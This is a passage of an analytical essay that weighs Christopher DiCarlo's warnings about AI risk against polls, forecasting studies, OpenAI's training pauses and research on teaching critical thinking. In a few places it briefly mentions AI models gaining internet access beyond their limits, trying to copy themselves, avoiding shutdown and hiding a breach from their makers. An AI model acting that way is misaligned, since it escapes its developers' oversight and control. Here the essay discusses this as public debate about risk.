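DiCarlo has an obvious bias by his own definition. He told Jacobsen that his job is to raise awareness of AI and "bang this gong as loudly as possible", and he had a book coming out. Dismissing him for that would be an ad hominem. He was also open about his role, and he drafted his accord on dangerous machines in the 1990s, long before he was paid to warn about them.

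A subtler problem is that DiCarlo belongs to a small group with one concern, and people in such groups mostly hear from each other. He said that only about 400 people were working on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much an audience can differ from the field. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, against a median of 5% in Grace's survey. The Harvard question was slightly different and came more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend. By his own rules of fair play, DiCarlo should seek views from outside his circle.

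He also relies on famous names, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Harris, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Hinton and Bengio helped invent modern AI, so their opinions carry some weight. Hawking was a physicist and had no comparable expertise in AI. LeCun is as eminent in the field as Bengio and thinks the risk is negligible, so a list of names can't show who is right. The list does show that cranks and film fans aren't the only people who worry about AI, and on a charitable reading DiCarlo included it only for that purpose.

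The word "inevitable", which DiCarlo quoted from Harris with apparent approval, fits poorly with "nobody knows", though the two are consistent if AGI is certain to arrive and only its behaviour is unknown. DiCarlo then improved the claim by making it conditional on developers continuing to scale up. He should have dropped "inevitable" altogether. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The word also undermines DiCarlo's accord, which makes sense only if somebody can stop AGI from being built.

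His boldest claim is that there is "no more important thing to worry about right now" than the rapid advance of AI. Publishers Weekly found a similar claim in *Building a God*, that controlling AI matters more than climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger, and called it hyperbolic. The reviewer also complained that DiCarlo doesn't specify how an AGI would gain consciousness and disobey its makers. But his argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since the paperclip machine would cause harm without being conscious.

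A narrower version of the claim, that AI is the largest single threat to humanity's survival, has some support. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about three of the five percentage points. Even if the forecast is right, AI isn't necessarily the most important thing to worry about. Hunger is killing people now, and aid workers know how to feed them, so a donation for food might do more good than one spent on an untested AI safeguard.

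Overstatement can also backfire. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei writes that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in which warnings people heed. But the same complaint could be made about DiCarlo, whose book is called *Building a God* and who worries that the god may turn "vengeful". He could say instead that AI is among the gravest risks people face and gets too little attention. In Grace's survey, 70 per cent of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

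### Is nobody braking?

DiCarlo told Jacobsen in 2024 that "nobody's putting the brakes on". Taken literally, this was too strong even then, because he said in the same interview that Britain, the EU, the United States and China had all set out how they would handle AI. He was closer to the truth if he meant that none of the leading companies was slowing down.

One of them, OpenAI, had paused some of its work twice by the autumn of 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The incident also bears on MP4, since a system got past its limits and its makers still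 got a second chance. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might keep its makers from noticing.

Other developers at least talked about slowing down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that in September Amodei published a call for the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly co-signed it, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, doubts the slowdown was ever meant to succeed.

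DiCarlo had predicted that a Trump government would say "drill, baby, drill" about AI. The pushback fits that prediction, but later events fit it less well. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter described the commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

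DiCarlo's claim that "nobody's putting the brakes on" is out of date, but he is calling for more than voluntary pauses. OpenAI's second pause lasted less than two weeks, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment. In May 2025 he described AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, which fits these events better, because a company in that position may slow down for a while and then speed up again when its rivals don't follow. On Mitch Joel's podcast *Six Pixels of Separation*, he proposed a kind of "Geneva Conventions" for AI, or a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

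## Would better public reasoning lead to better decisions about AI?

DiCarlo expects better decisions about AI if more people know what the companies are doing and can reason about it. He told Jacobsen in 2024 that if an AI gets loose and starts shutting down electrical grids, people will wonder why nobody informed them and why they had no say. He concludes that people have a right to know about the race to build AGI and to vote for politicians who know about it too. He also wants informed citizens to lobby, boycott companies and protest.

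If the public has a right to know, somebody has a duty to inform it accurately. DiCarlo calls this epistemic responsibility, the duty to gather information with due diligence before informing others. Experts bear more of it than other people because the public can't easily check what they say. An engineer who assures a newspaper that her company's model is safe should have read the test results first, and so should a campaigner who calls the same model dangerous. In his 2025 conversation with Euchner, DiCarlo argued that technologists need critical thinking as well as moral reasoning. He also called public awareness, ethical training and global governance essential, so he doesn't think awareness is enough.

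### What people already know

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that "the majority of the world has no idea this is happening right now", referring to the race to build a machine that may be impossible to control. Far more people have heard of AI than could describe that race.

In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how much they had heard or read about AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). 48% said a lot and 48% said a little. Those two groups together already made up 94% in 2024, the year of DiCarlo's interview. But when Pew asked what technology first came to mind, the most common answer was chatbots (29%), and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. People also do not feel better informed than they did. In March 2026, 45% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% eleven months earlier.

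Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans polled were very or somewhat concerned in September that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who had never considered the idea could still answer "somewhat concerned" when asked, so this doesn't show that 73% already knew about the risk.

Changes over time are more informative. In 2025, YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a longer-term rise among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61% more recently, while the share of conservatives who were concerned went from 45% to 44%. If both groups had simply learned the same facts, concern would probably have changed in both. Bias in DiCarlo's broad sense, from friends and media, probably explains part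 of the gap.

His claim was therefore too broad for the United States, at least by 2026. It may still hold elsewhere, since American polls can't show what most of the world knows. Morris notes that attitudes to AI in China and parts of the Global South differ greatly from American ones.

American voters seem to lack a reason to put AI first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair to them, since a voter with two choices may pick rent and health care because politicians can do something about those. Still, a politician who reads the same poll has little reason to spend time on AI. Louder warnings from DiCarlo may only tell people what they already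 believe.

They also largely agree with him about safeguards. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support might shrink if pollsters mentioned a drawback that people would feel, such as a delay to a cancer drug. The general mood has hardly changed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, a difference that could be due to chance.

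### Three high schools in Ontario

DiCarlo's slower remedy is to teach people to reason while they are still at school. In the summer of 2014, after he had lobbied politicians, officials and teachers for about five years, Ontario's education ministry and the trustees of the Upper Grand District School Board let him develop a pilot project for three high schools, according to his 2015 article. He believed the board would be the first in Canada to run a pilot mainly for teaching standardised critical thinking. He planned to teach the ABCs to the teachers, who would then teach their students. He complained that Ontario's existing approach was "à la carte" and said he saw the results in first- and second-year college and university students who reasoned poorly.

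His main argument for the project was fairness. If every student learns the same rules of reasoning, they can all state their views clearly and understand other people's. He wrote that anyone who objects would have to explain why it is acceptable to give one group better access to these skills than another.

That last step is a false dichotomy. A trustee could oppose the project because she would rather spend the money on reading or prefers a different course, and still want every student to have the alternative. Fairness is a good reason to offer a useful course to everyone, but somebody first has to show that it is useful.

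The pilot could have helped to show it. The 2015 article describes the plan, before the teaching had begun. Looking back with Jacobsen in 2024, DiCarlo spoke of "some success" under Ontario's Liberals in getting pilots started and generating interest, but mentioned no test scores. He called getting critical thinking into schools the toughest thing of his career. He plans to keep lobbying and now cares even more about elementary schools, where he thinks the teaching has to start.

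He also makes the much larger claim that critical thinking makes countries richer. He told Jacobsen that the most successful countries have such good GDPs and such happy people because they have nearly universal literacy and build critical thinking into their schools. The 2015 article cites a correlation between literacy and GDP, but literacy isn't critical thinking, since a person can read fluently without questioning what they read. Wealth may also cause literacy, because rich countries can afford better schools, or a third factor such as stable government may cause both. DiCarlo doesn't establish which came first, although he warns students about post hoc reasoning in the same article.

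### Whether the teaching works

Better evidence comes from studies that compare students who took a course with students who didn't. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Philip Abrami and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 results from experiments and quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment) that used standardised tests. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. That gain is worthwhile but wouldn't transform a country's politics. Results varied widely between studies. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all seemed to help.

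Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018) found a larger effect for a method close to DiCarlo's houses. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* describes a twelve-week university seminar in which students used software to diagram arguments from philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. They improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The study didn't assign students at random, so some of the gap may reflect who wanted to take the seminar. DiCarlo has suggested a two-week module that fits into any course. Two weeks with an ordinary class teacher would give students far less practice and feedback, so he shouldn't expect the same gain.

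The cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham raised a more basic difficulty in *Critical Thinking* (2007), arguing that people can't think well about a subject they know little about. Suppose a headline says that an AI model tried to copy itself to another computer. A student who has learned the ABCs will ask who ran the study and how. But to understand the answer, she needs to know that researchers often build artificial situations to see what a model will do, and that a model may behave differently outside them. The law school questions can't show whether Willingham is right, because they are designed to need no specialist knowledge.

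DiCarlo has a reasonable reply, since he told Jacobsen that schools could use the module, a standalone course, or both. A computing teacher could explain how companies train a language model and then have the class draw the house for that headline. Abrami and his colleagues found effective ways to teach both general and subject-specific skills, so schools don't have to choose. But a higher test score at seventeen may not lead to a better vote on AI at forty, and neither study followed anyone for that long.

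### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

DiCarlo promised Ontario's educators that clearer arguments would resolve disputes more quickly, even where people went on disagreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes a demanding test of that promise. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, forecast, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

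The sceptics and the worriers hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups disagree. The institute found that each could summarise the other's arguments well, though a reader who commented on the results noticed that the sceptics had left out the opening point of the worriers' own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

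Both the sceptics and the worriers put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers started from the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause some very bad outcome over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%. Such outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

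The groups were small, and the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the worriers. People with settled views are harder to persuade than undecided voters, so careful argument may have more effect on the public than it had on them. Still, the result counts against the idea that people who follow the rules of fair play will end up agreeing about AI. DiCarlo's fourth rule is to expect disagreement, which fits this outcome better than his promise of quicker resolutions.

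The participants did find out what might change their minds. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, so a test result would do more to persuade them than the paperclip story. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

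The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasters in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and had them answer many of the questions under specific scenarios of AI progress. This is useful because two people who give different odds of disaster may agree about how dangerous a very capable system would be and disagree only about whether anyone will build one soon.

### Sorting the claims people hear

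Most people will never spend eighty hours on the question. They read about AI in headlines and posts, and Morris designed the VET framework to help them judge the claims they find there. Readers identify a claim's position on three questions: whether AI is good or bad (valence), how well it works (effectiveness), and how fast progress, adoption and social effects will come (trajectory). Morris uses the answers to describe four common American narratives about AI, all of which she thinks mislead the public.

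| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Morris's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | People trust current systems too much. |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | People overestimate unlikely disasters and reject useful AI. |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | People ignore tools that already work. |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | People and governments prepare too late. |

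VET is quicker to use than the ABCs and good at exposing assumptions about speed. Morris points to self-driving cars, which have spread much more slowly than people predicted even though the technology exists. A reader who remembers this example will ask whether a forecast about AI is about what a system can do or how soon people will use it.

But sorting a claim doesn't test it. When Morris says that Doom narratives lead people to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", she assumes the answer to the question that divided the two groups of forecasters. She also thinks Denial writers appear to contradict themselves when they call AI ineffective yet fear its rapid adoption. Anyone who drew the argument as a house would see that the two claims are compatible, because a company can replace good workers with bad software.

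DiCarlo is hard to place. He expects powerful AI soon, which puts him with Hype and Doom, but he told Jacobsen that he wants "the very best" AI can give. His valence depends on whether people keep control, so a mark halfway along the scale would make him look neutral. Morris illustrates VET with examples but doesn't test whether learning it helps readers judge claims better.

She does cite one finding that helps DiCarlo. Research by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) suggests that Doom narratives make people more afraid of existential risk but no less concerned about AI's other harms. If that holds up, he can talk about extinction without distracting people from harms such as biased mortgage software.

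### Institutions first

Someone refused a mortgage by an algorithm could know all the ABCs and still be unable to say what was wrong with the decision, because the bank hasn't shown her its reasons. Many of the experts in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) are concerned with this kind of problem. They think individual grit and adapting after the fact won't be enough, and they call for an "institutions-first" agenda. Their proposals for governments include treaties, independent safety audits before release and a way for people to contest algorithmic decisions about them. Lee Rainie, who directs the Elon University centre that ran the project, told Elon News Network that many of the experts want institutions to prepare and guide the public instead of leaving individuals to cope alone.

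DiCarlo's five questions about studies reveal some weaknesses in the survey. The centre invited more than 4,000 experts and heard from 386. They weren't a random sample, so the finding that 82% expect AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years applies to those respondents, not to experts in general. Language models were also used to help identify themes in the answers. But the case for institutions rests more on examples like the mortgage than on how many experts agree.

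The experts still see a role for education. They want schools to teach "existential literacy", which includes discernment, reflection on one's own thinking and responsibility for one's own decisions. Much of this overlaps with the ABCs, but students would also consider what they value and how technology shapes those values.

Institutions need a reasoning public too. Rainie observed that trust in public education, government and religious organisations has declined, and said that people will have to rebuild these institutions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But blanket distrust is a poor guide, because a voter who distrusts everyone can't tell an auditor who inspects the model from one who only reads the company's press release. DiCarlo's five questions would help her tell them apart.

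DiCarlo wants both an informed public and a regulator with the power to punish, like the one in his 1990s accord. A regulator can apply the same rule to every company, which informed individuals can't do. An engineer who refuses to build a dangerous system may lose her job to someone who will, and customers who boycott one company may send its business to a more reckless rival. Voters can judge whether the regulator is applying its rule to everyone even if they disagree about the odds of extinction, since someone who puts them at 20% and someone who puts them at 0.12% can both check whether inspectors got into a company's building.
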